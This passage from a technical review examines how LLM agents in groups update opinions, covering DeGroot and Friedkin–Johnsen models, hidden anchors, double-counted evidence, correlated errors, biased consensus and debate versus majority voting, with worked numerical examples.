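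The same pull toward a model's own view can look like movement away from a peer. Suppose a model has stated an estimate of 50 percent for a claim, its own unstated view is 5 percent, and a peer's estimate is 80 percent. If the model averages these with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it ends at 38 percent, and its realized weight on the peer is −0.4. The peer still pulled the result upward, since a peer estimate of 60 percent would have left the model at 34 percent. A negative weight can therefore come from an average that includes a third, unstated opinion, although Dhayalkar correctly concludes that it cannot come from averaging the two stated opinions alone.

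### Drift, wording and the network in groups

The pull also affects groups. If two agents give each other the same weight, an exchange leaves the average of their opinions unchanged. In Dhayalkar's measurements, this average moved by 0.07 to 0.25 per exchange, depending on the model.

Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. Depending on the model, the gap between the highest and lowest opinion widened in 5.9 to 25.6 percent of rounds. It never widened when the same exchanges followed the DeGroot model. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 for 30 rounds using a function fitted to the single exchanges, because running the models themselves would have cost too much.

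In the DeGroot model, raising everyone's starting opinion by ten points raises the consensus by ten points. In the large simulations it raised the final average by almost nothing for Llama and the two smallest models, and by 1.7 to 4.9 points for four others. (Some of the groups drifted into believing false claims.)

Message wording mattered more. With neutral messages, simulated groups based on Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average credence, or stated probability, of 0.76. When the speakers said they were certain, the groups ended at 0.48. A longer neutral message gave 0.73, so length does not explain the difference. For seven of the eight models, messages expressing certainty led to a lower final average than neutral ones.

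The network had hardly any effect on the final average. Dhayalkar compared 27 networks by their number of connections and their algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a network is overall, and neither explained any of the variation. In the groups of 12, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, compared with up to 0.82 for changing the model.

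This result challenges classical theory less than the paper's title suggests. In the DeGroot model, algebraic connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees, but not which opinion it settles on. If starting opinions are scattered at random across a large connected network, the DeGroot consensus is also close to the starting average, whatever the connections. Abedini and colleagues studied the position of one unusual agent, which is a different question, so both results can hold.

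### Committed agents

Dhayalkar also fixed the credence of up to 10 percent of the simulated agents at 0.95. In the DeGroot model, such agents would eventually bring a connected group to their opinion. In these simulations, they moved the final average by at most 0.15, but they often prevented agreement. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7 to 16.7 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and from 100 percent to zero with Llama.

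A pull toward the model's own view would explain why the committed agents failed to win over the group. If committed agents make up a tenth of the group, and each ordinary agent gives half its weight to the model's own fixed view and half to a random neighbor, the committed agents account for only 0.5 × 0.1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 9 percent, of the weight in the ordinary agents' final opinions.

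The definition of consensus may explain part of the fragmentation. A run counted as a consensus if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the committed agents, a group with 10 percent of agents at 0.95 and the rest at 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135 and would not count as a consensus. The definition probably doesn't fully explain the Llama results, because Llama groups also failed to agree on the true claim, where ordinary agents tended to end with high credence.

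### Hidden anchors

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, built the pull toward a model's own view into the equation:

new opinion = old opinion + α(neighbor's opinion − old opinion) + β(anchor − old opinion).

The anchor is an unstated opinion that the researchers estimate from the discussion. Setting β to zero gives the DeGroot model, and using the agent's starting opinion as the anchor gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

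Three agents in a ring, each hearing from only one other, diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. They revised their answers for five rounds, giving probabilities and short explanations. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times on each of three models, for 90 runs. They calculated R² for changes in opinion, so a forecast of no change would score about zero. They also fitted the parameters to two runs of a case and tested them on the third.

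| Model | DeGroot, fitted / new run | Friedkin–Johnsen, fitted / new run | Hidden anchor, fitted / new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.12 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.12 | 0.61 / −0.94 |

Adding the anchor always improves the fit, as extra parameters do, but it clearly improved predictions of new runs only for Llama. In 77 percent of Llama's runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than ten points above the highest starting probability, compared with about a quarter of runs for the other two models. In one case it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Llama's groups still chose the correct disease less often, in 43 percent of runs compared with 57 percent for the other models' groups.

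Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from only one model. They also inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than looking for them inside the model. Neither classical model explained more than 13 percent of the variation in opinion changes in new runs.

A larger test supports the idea of an outside pull. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had 30 agents argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control on random networks, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They added a bias to the opinion dynamics model, which pulls all the agents toward the same opinion. In new runs, the bias cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 percent. Adding stubbornness hardly improved the predictions, and separate weights for each pair of agents gave little or no improvement over equal weights.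 The bias may reflect the prompts or the method for scoring opinions as well as the language model's beliefs.

In each round, an agent's starting opinion had a weight of at most 0.04, and the bias had a weight of between 0.17 and 0.37. In the long run, the combined weight of all the starting opinions is the starting opinion's weight divided by the sum of these two weights, whatever the network. This ranges from 0 to 0.12 across the nine combinations of model and topic, whereas in the Friedkin–Johnsen model it is always 1.

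Suppose the three agents buying servers, whose starting opinions were 40, 50 and 30 servers, each have a stubbornness of 0.2. A quarter of that pulls each agent toward its own starting opinion, and the rest pulls it toward 60 servers, a number the underlying model is biased toward. The bias raises the average final opinion from 41.8 servers to 0.25 × 41.8 + 0.75 × 60 = 55.4 servers, which is higher than any agent's starting opinion. The influence weights of the planner, the researcher and the critic shrink to 0.096, 0.099 and 0.055, for a total of 0.25.

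Attachment to starting opinions can also protect a group from small biases. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each language model distorts opinions in its own way. The distortion builds up in groups that follow the DeGroot model, but stubborn agents prevent most of this buildup. For example, if every message makes an opinion sound two points higher than it is, a DeGroot group drifts up by 40 points in 20 rounds. With a stubbornness of 0.2, the total drift never exceeds 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8 points.

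### Influence weights that change from fit to fit

Even when averaging fits a conversation well, the estimated weights may be unreliable. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents post short messages about a fictional person for 20 rounds. Each agent began with a different assigned stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a program scored the tone of every post. In one condition, every prompt also included the agent's own first post, to imitate the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

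When all five agents used the same language model, the fit depended heavily on which one. The total residual for the DeGroot equation was 0.009 with DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 with Mistral Large. The average stubbornness in the Friedkin–Johnsen fits was low, between 0.02 and 0.18.

He and colleagues then put five different models in one group and estimated who listened to whom. Their fitted matrices imply these long-run influence weights:

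| Fitted model | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large gets nearly all the influence in the second row because it is the only agent with more than a trace of stubbornness, at 0.14. The choice of equation explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama have no stubbornness in the Friedkin–Johnsen fit, so both equations are the same for them, yet their listening weights changed. DeepSeek's weight on Qwen was 0.76 in one fit and zero in the other. The two conditions also used different prompts, and one conversation provides only 19 updates for estimating each agent's five weights.

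Influence also varies from question to question. Bause and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study of stubborn attackers, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to groups of five agents and found that its parameters changed considerably between questions. A few agents usually dominated, and an agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. The groups consistently reached consensus, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts only under special conditions, such as little or no stubbornness.

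### What could reconcile the studies

The source of the starting opinions may explain much of the disagreement. In Abedini and colleagues' study, the honest agents started from their own answers, so a pull toward the language model's own view would look like stubbornness, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model would fit. Dhayalkar assigned the starting opinions, as did Probine and colleagues, which makes it possible to tell that pull from stubbornness. However, the agents that Pokharel and Dantu studied also started from their own answers, and Llama still moved well beyond its starting answers.

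The choice of models probably matters too. Llama 3.1 was strongly drawn to its own view in all three studies that included it, but Abedini and colleagues did not test any Llama model. They tested larger versions of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the two families for which Pokharel and Dantu found little evidence of a hidden anchor.

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. The smallest models did worst in both main studies, but Qwen2.5-3B stayed within the range of opinions more often than the 7B version. Of the three models Pokharel and Dantu tested, the largest departed furthest from averaging.

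Dhayalkar's agents saw only a number from their peer, while Abedini and colleagues' agents exchanged reasons. A number alone gives a model little reason to revise its estimate, so the model may default to its prior. But Probine and colleagues found a strong bias among agents that argued with one another, so exchanging arguments does not guarantee that agents will average their opinions. Agents may also behave differently when they report probabilities for five options than when they state their confidence in one claim. None of these studies varied the format while keeping the model and the question the same.

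The two main studies also set different standards. Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen parameters to each discussion. Dhayalkar compared the agents with a DeGroot model that always gave the peer a weight of 0.5, and did not fit a Friedkin–Johnsen model. An averaging model with weights fitted afterward can describe a discussion that a fixed-weight model fails to predict. A stricter test would estimate the weights on one set of questions and use them to predict discussions of other questions.

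All the models in these studies are less capable than today's strongest. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer training may lead models to give more weight to the conversation and less to a fixed stance, but say they cannot establish this from the three models they tested.

### What an influence weight means without averaging

When agents are also pulled toward the model's own view, influence weights still predict the effect of changing a starting opinion, but they add up to less than 1. In the server example, the planner's weight fell from 0.384 to 0.096, so raising its starting opinion by 10 servers would raise the average final opinion by about one server instead of 3.8. The three agents' relative weights stayed the same, so a PageRank score would still rank them correctly, but attributing the final opinion entirely to their starting opinions would overstate their influence fourfold.

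An agent can also affect the outcome when its starting opinion has an influence weight of zero. Suppose the whole pull of 0.2 is toward each agent's own unstated view, which is 60 servers for the planner and 45 for the other two. The average final opinion is then 0.384 × 60 + 0.616 × 45 = 50.8 servers, whatever opinions the agents start with. Replacing the planner with an agent whose unstated view is 45 would lower that average by 5.8 servers.

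If an agent's update rule also depends on wording or on how far apart the opinions are, as in Dhayalkar's measurements, no single weight describes the agent. We can still ask how much the result would change if the planner had said 50 servers instead of 40, with the same question, wording and colleagues. The result could fall, or rise by more than 10 servers, so this effect can't be read as the planner's share of the result.

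## Repeated evidence and echo chambers

Agreement among agents is evidence for a claim when each agent had its own reason to accept it. Agreement can lose this value when one piece of evidence travels around a loop and agents count it again as new. It can also lose it when agents agree because of shared training, shared context or a tendency to conform, even if no message is repeated. A record of sources can deal with repeated evidence, but it won't show that two models learned the same mistake in training.

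### One piece of evidence, counted again

The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds correspond to log-odds of zero, and the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add together.

Suppose two agents start at even odds on a claim, and each finds an independent piece of evidence for it worth log-odds of 1. Either piece alone makes the claim 73 percent likely, and the two together, worth log-odds of 2, make it 88 percent likely. Now suppose each agent reports its current log-odds in every round, and the other adds that figure to its own.

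| Round | Each agent's log-odds | Probability | Times each piece is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Own piece once |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 99.97% | 4 |

The first exchange gives the right answer. In the second, each agent receives a value of 2 from the other, half of which is its own evidence. By the third, both agents expect to be wrong in about one case in 3,000, but with this evidence they would be wrong in about one in eight.

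With two agents, repetition inflates confidence but doesn't change the conclusion, while in larger loops it can do both. In the three-agent example, the planner hears from the researcher and the critic, the researcher hears from the planner, and the critic hears from the researcher. Suppose the researcher has evidence worth 1 in favor of a claim, and the other two each have independent evidence worth 0.6 against it. The total is −0.2, so the claim is 45 percent likely.

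After three rounds of adding, the planner has counted the researcher's evidence seven times, its own five times and the critic's four times. Its log-odds are now 1.6, so it assigns the claim a probability of 83 percent. The researcher and the critic also end up rating the claim more likely than not, at 69 and 73 percent.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) uses the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to account for repetition. In its model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. DeGroot averaging stops confidence from growing without limit, but it still counts old information again in every round. Participants made a similar mistake in the laboratory experiment reported in *Influential Listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), where people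 gained influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners.

### Tracking sources

The rumor problem in trust networks is the same error applied to ratings. Alice and Bob each trust Charlie because the other vouches for him. Hang and colleagues avoid counting a witness twice by keeping only the most trusted route to each one. In the network where adding every route turned 70 good and 5 bad experiences into 118 and 10, this rule gives 58 and 4. These figures are below the true counts because the method discounts evidence that arrives through imperfectly trusted agents. An agent can apply the rule only if it knows which witness each report came from.

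*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) applies the idea to beliefs. Each report carries a set of roots, the original pieces of evidence it rests on, and an agent combines reports by taking the union of their sets. In the two-agent example, both agents hold the same two roots after the first exchange. Later messages add no roots, so the agents' belief stays at 88 percent however long they talk.

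Persistent agents need the same check on their memories, which may hold several summaries of one document. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) counts two records as independent support only if both have known roots and share none of them.

These methods depend on a complete and truthful provenance record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, found no benchmark that tests a whole provenance chain. The record can also omit a common cause, so two judgments with no link between them in a provenance graph may still not be independent. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives the example of one model that writes a skill for an agent, infers what the skill should do, generates test examples and judges the results. Its favorable assessments could then all reflect the same misunderstanding of the goal.

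Ignoring the sources of reports does more harm as the number of reports grows. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured coverage, the share of cases in which a stated range contains the true value, in more than 20,000 calls to a real agent. When the number of reports rose from 1 to 32 but their underlying sources stayed the same, coverage under naive aggregation fell from 94 to 26 percent. Coverage did not fall when the reports had independent sources.

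### Counting each source once can discard evidence

A source may send several reports that overlap but are not copies. Three readings from one thermometer share any calibration error, but averaging them still reduces random error. An agent that counts only one report per source loses this benefit.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this loss in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Language models estimated the probability of a hidden yes-or-no state from three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source and told the models how the reports had arisen. The researchers could then compare each answer with the exact probability.

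The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source. The probabilities in the last column assume even starting odds and no other source.

| Error correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once is correct only in the last row. In all 744 cases where the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were told to count each source once and did so almost perfectly, which made their answers worse. The average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points if the answers had been exact before. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the average squared distance by 0.030 when errors were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when the reports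 were copies.

Good source tracking therefore needs to record how strongly the reports depend on each other, as well as where they came from. The models in this experiment had that information, but agents in ordinary conversations rarely do.

### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

The same problem arises when several robots or sensors estimate one position and share their estimates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends exchanging the new part of each measurement instead of the full updated estimate, because the new parts are closer to independent. In the two-agent example, each agent would send its log-odds of 1 once, then send nothing more until it found new evidence.

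When agents can't separate the new from the old, they can use covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, it chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂, and x = v[wx₁/v₁ + (1 − w)x₂/v₂].

Suppose the planner estimates 40 servers and the researcher 50, each with a variance of 25. Treating the estimates as independent gives 45 servers with a variance of 12.5. Covariance intersection with w = 0.5 also gives 45, but the variance stays at 25, so combining the estimates doesn't increase precision. The true variance of the average is 12.5(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. This is between 12.5 and 25 if ρ is not negative, and it never exceeds the 25 that covariance intersection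 gives.

This guarantee holds for any amount of overlap, provided the original variances are not too small. When the evidence is independent, however, the method overstates the uncertainty. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method as treating all data as totally correlated.

The methods require different knowledge and leave the two agents with different beliefs. The last row of the table applies the cautious rule to log-odds by averaging them.

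| Method | What an agent must know | Belief after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything heard | Nothing | Close to 100% |
| Track sources | The roots of every report, and how they depend on each other | 88% |
| Send only new evidence | What it has already sent, and which evidence is its own | 88% |
| Combine cautiously | How reliable each estimate is by itself | 73% |

Language-model agents rarely give a reliable variance for their estimates, so even the cautious method requires testing how closely each agent's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

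### The effective number of voices

Agents can reach the same wrong answer without exchanging a message. If n estimates have the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n times that of one estimate. For independent estimates it would be 1/n. The group is therefore worth

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent voices. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8.

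| Agents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Adding agents cannot raise the number above 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula's use for correlated votes to Boland and Ladha, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits Kish, who published it in 1965. The formula describes only random error. If every agent estimates ten servers too many, the average is also ten too high.

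A researcher who measures only how agents vary around their own model's average answer can easily miss the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimation questions whose answers ranged over many orders of magnitude. Agents running the same model varied almost independently around that model's average answer to each question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the errors in those averages correlated across models at 0.60 to 0.69, after corrections for extreme values and for the size of the answer. At a correlation of 0.65, any number of models is equivalent to at most 1.5 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families, so mixing developers would not have helped much.

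Voting runs into the same limit. Suppose each model has an 80 percent chance of being wrong on one question in ten, and a 10 percent chance on the rest. Each model is then wrong 17 percent of the time overall. If the models made errors independently of one another at that rate, a very large majority vote would almost never fail. But because their errors are concentrated on the same questions, the vote fails on almost all of the hard tenth, and adding more models doesn't help.

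In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) prove that shared errors leave such a floor in their model of majority voting. They then examined 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no tests. Their predictions of committee losses on new questions had an R² of 0.84 when they assumed independent errors, and 0.97 when they included the dependence between models.

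Different models can give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

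Shared errors also make agents easier to mislead when they talk to each other. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts another model's error more often when it already considers that wrong answer plausible. An agent with the same training is especially likely to give such an answer.

### Consensus from a small shared bias

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) studied how a slight shared preference can become near-unanimity. In the simplest tests, agents chose between two neutral symbols, or decided whether a man or a woman should get a set of tasks. In each later round, each agent saw the others' last choices and chose again. Neither task had a correct answer, so any consensus on one option showed a bias.

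Okawa adapted a model from the physics of magnets, in which atoms tend to align with their neighbors. Let m be the share of agents choosing the preferred option minus the share choosing the other. Leaving out the random noise of small groups, m changes from round to round as

m(t + 1) = tanh[(c m(t) + b)/T].

Here c is the total pull of the other agents, b is the shared bias, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The function tanh keeps m between −1 and 1. When c/T exceeds 1, the group can amplify even a tiny bias into a large majority. With b = 0.1, the share of agents that end on the preferred option is:

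| Pull of other agents | T = 1 | T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 55% | 62% |
| c = 0.5 | 60% | 94% |

Eleven models broadly showed this pattern, though the transition was gradual rather than sharp because the groups were small. Okawa also tested groups of six or ten agents on two practical tasks. Agents building stock portfolios came to concentrate on American companies, and agents comparing answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored those from their own model. At temperatures below 0.5, both biases took hold within one or two rounds. The portfolios then earned lower returns, and the agents' judgments agreed less often with human ratings.

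At a low temperature, identical agents repeat their preferred answer even if they ignore one another, as the first row of the table shows. Okawa's fits to the task-assignment data gave the GPT models a negative pull, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. GPT-4.1 Nano's near-unanimity on that task may therefore come more from a repeated preference than from conformity. DeepSeek had the strongest positive pull.

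Mixing different agents weakened the bias. In groups of three copies of one model, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias that Okawa imposed. In groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, it ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing temperatures within a group also reduced bias in both practical tasks and improved performance.

### Agreement that was there from the start

Agents can end a debate in agreement without having changed their views. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, an agent received an instruction to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone.

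Agents given friendly instructions reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the committee, compared with 10 to 19 percent for agents given hostile instructions. But in two-agent debates, agents changed their own answer to the question in only about 5 percent of turns, and an agent's last answer was the same as its first in 92 to 97 percent of cases.

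Qian then secretly told one agent to oppose its partner's main conclusion. The partner's rate of strong agreement fell from 50 to 6 percent, yet it changed its answer in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction. But when an agent in a two-agent debate replied to pushback with strong agreement, it changed its answer in 55 to 100 percent of cases.

Part of this stability may come from an agent's own earlier answers, which can act like another participant's opinion. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a 46 percent probability when given only the question, but 93 percent when the conversation also included its earlier answer.

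The survey questions had no correct answers, so Qian did not test whether the debates improved accuracy. The results do show that late agreement in such a debate adds little information beyond the first answers.

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) set the starting disagreement themselves instead. They placed 100 agents on networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency to connect with others who think alike. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Some started at "strongly agree" and the rest at "strongly disagree" on a seven-point scale, in proportions of 50/50, 30/70 or 10/90. After hearing a neighbor's argument, an agent could accept it and move one point closer, reject it and move one point away, or ignore it. They ran each setting ten times, with 100 rounds per run.

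Llama 3.2 3B drifted toward agreement when many links crossed between the camps, while Gemma 3 4B barely moved on any network until the researchers told each agent how its neighbors' opinions were distributed. With that information and every link crossing between the camps, both models shifted toward agreement even when only 30 percent of agents had started there. In the Llama groups, about 90 percent of agents came to agree. When agents had links only to their own camp, the starting majority stayed dominant.

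The network partly explains these shifts, which look like conformity. If every link crosses between the camps, an agent in the majority hears only from agents in the minority, who disagree with it. That can't explain why Llama also moved toward the view of a 10 percent minority when most links ran within each camp. Cau and colleagues had given the positive view to the minority because earlier work suggested that language models accept positive opinions more readily, and that tendency probably contributed here. An observer who saw only the final 90 percent could not tell whether a better argument had produced it.

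### Conformity and persuasion by reasons

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated several causes of changed answers. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and reasoning.

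In 37 percent of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without this control, many of those changes would have been attributed to the influence of other agents. When the agent kept its answer on reconsidering alone, it switched to another agent's answer in 29 percent of cases after seeing the other answers without reasoning. In a further 487 cases, it switched only when the answers came with reasoning.

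| What the agent needed before it changed | Cases | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another chance to answer | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| Other agents' answers | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Other agents' reasoning | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

Each row excludes the cases in the rows above it, so the last row contains the agents that were hardest to persuade, and the table does not fairly compare the effects of answers and reasons. Even so, changes that required reasoning were no more likely to correct an error than to introduce one.

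A wrong answer can also be more persuasive when it comes with a false explanation. In another test, Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 percent of the time when it came alone and 87 percent when it came with a plausible but false explanation. On the same material, the rate rose from 20 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus. The explanations were longer than the bare answers, so length may account for some of the difference.

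Discouraging agents from copying one another does not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were likely to adopt another agent's answer, and urged the top fifth to think independently. The agents then copied fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

### Debate compared with voting

Debate often looks useful because a group that debates does better than one agent working alone, but the group could also vote on its first answers without debating. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five agents on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy. The debate results use the format and number of rounds with the best average for each model.

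| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The largest loss was in arithmetic. Voting among Qwen agents gave 99 percent accuracy, but two rounds of debate among all five agents lowered it to 76 percent and five rounds to 67 percent. Debate did better than voting on some other benchmarks, such as commonsense questions, where Qwen agents scored 85.7 percent in their best debate and 83.0 percent by voting.

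Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a model in which an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and adds one whenever it hears that answer. Suppose each agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60 percent. If it hears five answers per round, including its own, it will on average hear three right ones and two wrong ones. After three rounds, its expected counts are 12 and 8, so its expected belief is still 60 percent but now rests on 20 counts instead of 5.

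This is persuasion bias again, since the later answers came from agents that had already heard the earlier ones. The proof that expected belief stays constant also treats each answer only as a vote, so it doesn't cover an agent that finds a mistake in another's calculation. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which answers carry information about an underlying concept and debate can beat the first majority vote under certain conditions.

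A fair test also has to give both methods the same computing budget. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small-model agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three benchmarks, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) made 980 comparisons at equal budgets. Independent sampling matched or beat debate in 93 percent of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5 percent. The gap nearly disappeared when budgets were generous, because reading other agents' messages then left more room for reasoning. One exception is a study cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), in which debate was 1.3 points ahead at an equal computing budget, although that difference was within the margin of error.

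Another alternative that uses less text is to have each agent reconsider its answer alone. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, voting on the first answers gave 76.2 percent accuracy. Voting after a full exchange of reasoning gave 77.4 percent, and so did voting after each agent had reconsidered alone. The exchange used 57 percent more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) likewise found that teams of identical 7- to 8-billion-parameter models gained nothing over isolated self-correction and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

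### When discussion corrects errors

Most of these tests gave every agent the same question and information, so discussion could add little. Discussion is more useful when agents know different things.

Suppose three agents have all read the same report, worth log-odds of −1 against a claim, and each has also found a separate piece of evidence worth 0.8 in its favor. Each agent's total is −0.2, so all three vote against the claim. Adding their totals counts the shared report three times and makes the error worse, at −0.6. If the agents exchange the evidence itself, they can count the report once and reach −1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4, or about 80 percent in favor. Voting on their first answers could not produce this result because all three were against the claim.

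Experiments by Kenton and colleagues, as described by Qian, offer some support for this. Models debated before a judge, and debate worked better than direct questioning when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Results on other tasks were mixed. Qian suggests giving agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences between models.

Even with the same information, discussion can spread a correct answer that some agents already have. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four other agents' answers and controlled how many were correct:

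| Correct answers among four colleagues | Accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A lone correct colleague helped only a little. In the original debates, about half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no correct colleague, and only 11 percent faced a correct majority. Agents showed some ability to recognize a correct answer when one was available. Wrong agents that could see a correct answer with reasoning adopted one 40 percent of the time, while correct agents switched to a wrong answer 32 percent of the time. Both rates are adjusted for how many colleagues supported the agent's first answer.

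Debate is more likely to correct a wrong majority when the team is diverse. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate overturned 64 percent of wrong first majorities in mixed teams and 43 percent in teams of identical models. The first exchange brought nearly all the benefit, raising accuracy from 84.6 to 87.2 percent in a test of ten mixed teams, and further rounds added nothing. Similarly, the two agents with log-odds of 1 pooled their evidence in one exchange and only repeated it in later ones.

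Discussion also needs a way to check which answers are right. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, which is possible when there is a calculation to verify or a program to run. Checks have to come early, and the agents have to use them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that agreed too soon were more likely to ignore tool results and later corrections.

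## Revised and withdrawn statements

Correcting a claim does not undo what other agents have already done with it. In the server conversation, the researcher changed its figure from 50 servers to 45 and the critic accepted the change, but the planner's order stayed at 50. If 45 is right, scoring each agent on its last statement gives the researcher and the critic an error of zero and the planner an error of five.

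That score doesn't show that the planner's 50 and the critic's 45 both came from the researcher. Going by the final numbers, the researcher also seems to have had no influence on the order, because the two now differ. The critic gets no credit for objecting that the load data looked old, which led to the correction.

### A record of claims and reasons

The time-unrolled graph keeps the old message and shows that the planner used it, but it doesn't show that the researcher has since withdrawn it. A record of claims can add the withdrawal. The researcher's first figure might have come from January's data and its second from March's.

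| Claim | Version | Content | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 1 | Peak load needs 50 servers | January's data | Withdrawn |
| Load | 2 | Peak load needs 45 servers | March's data | Current |
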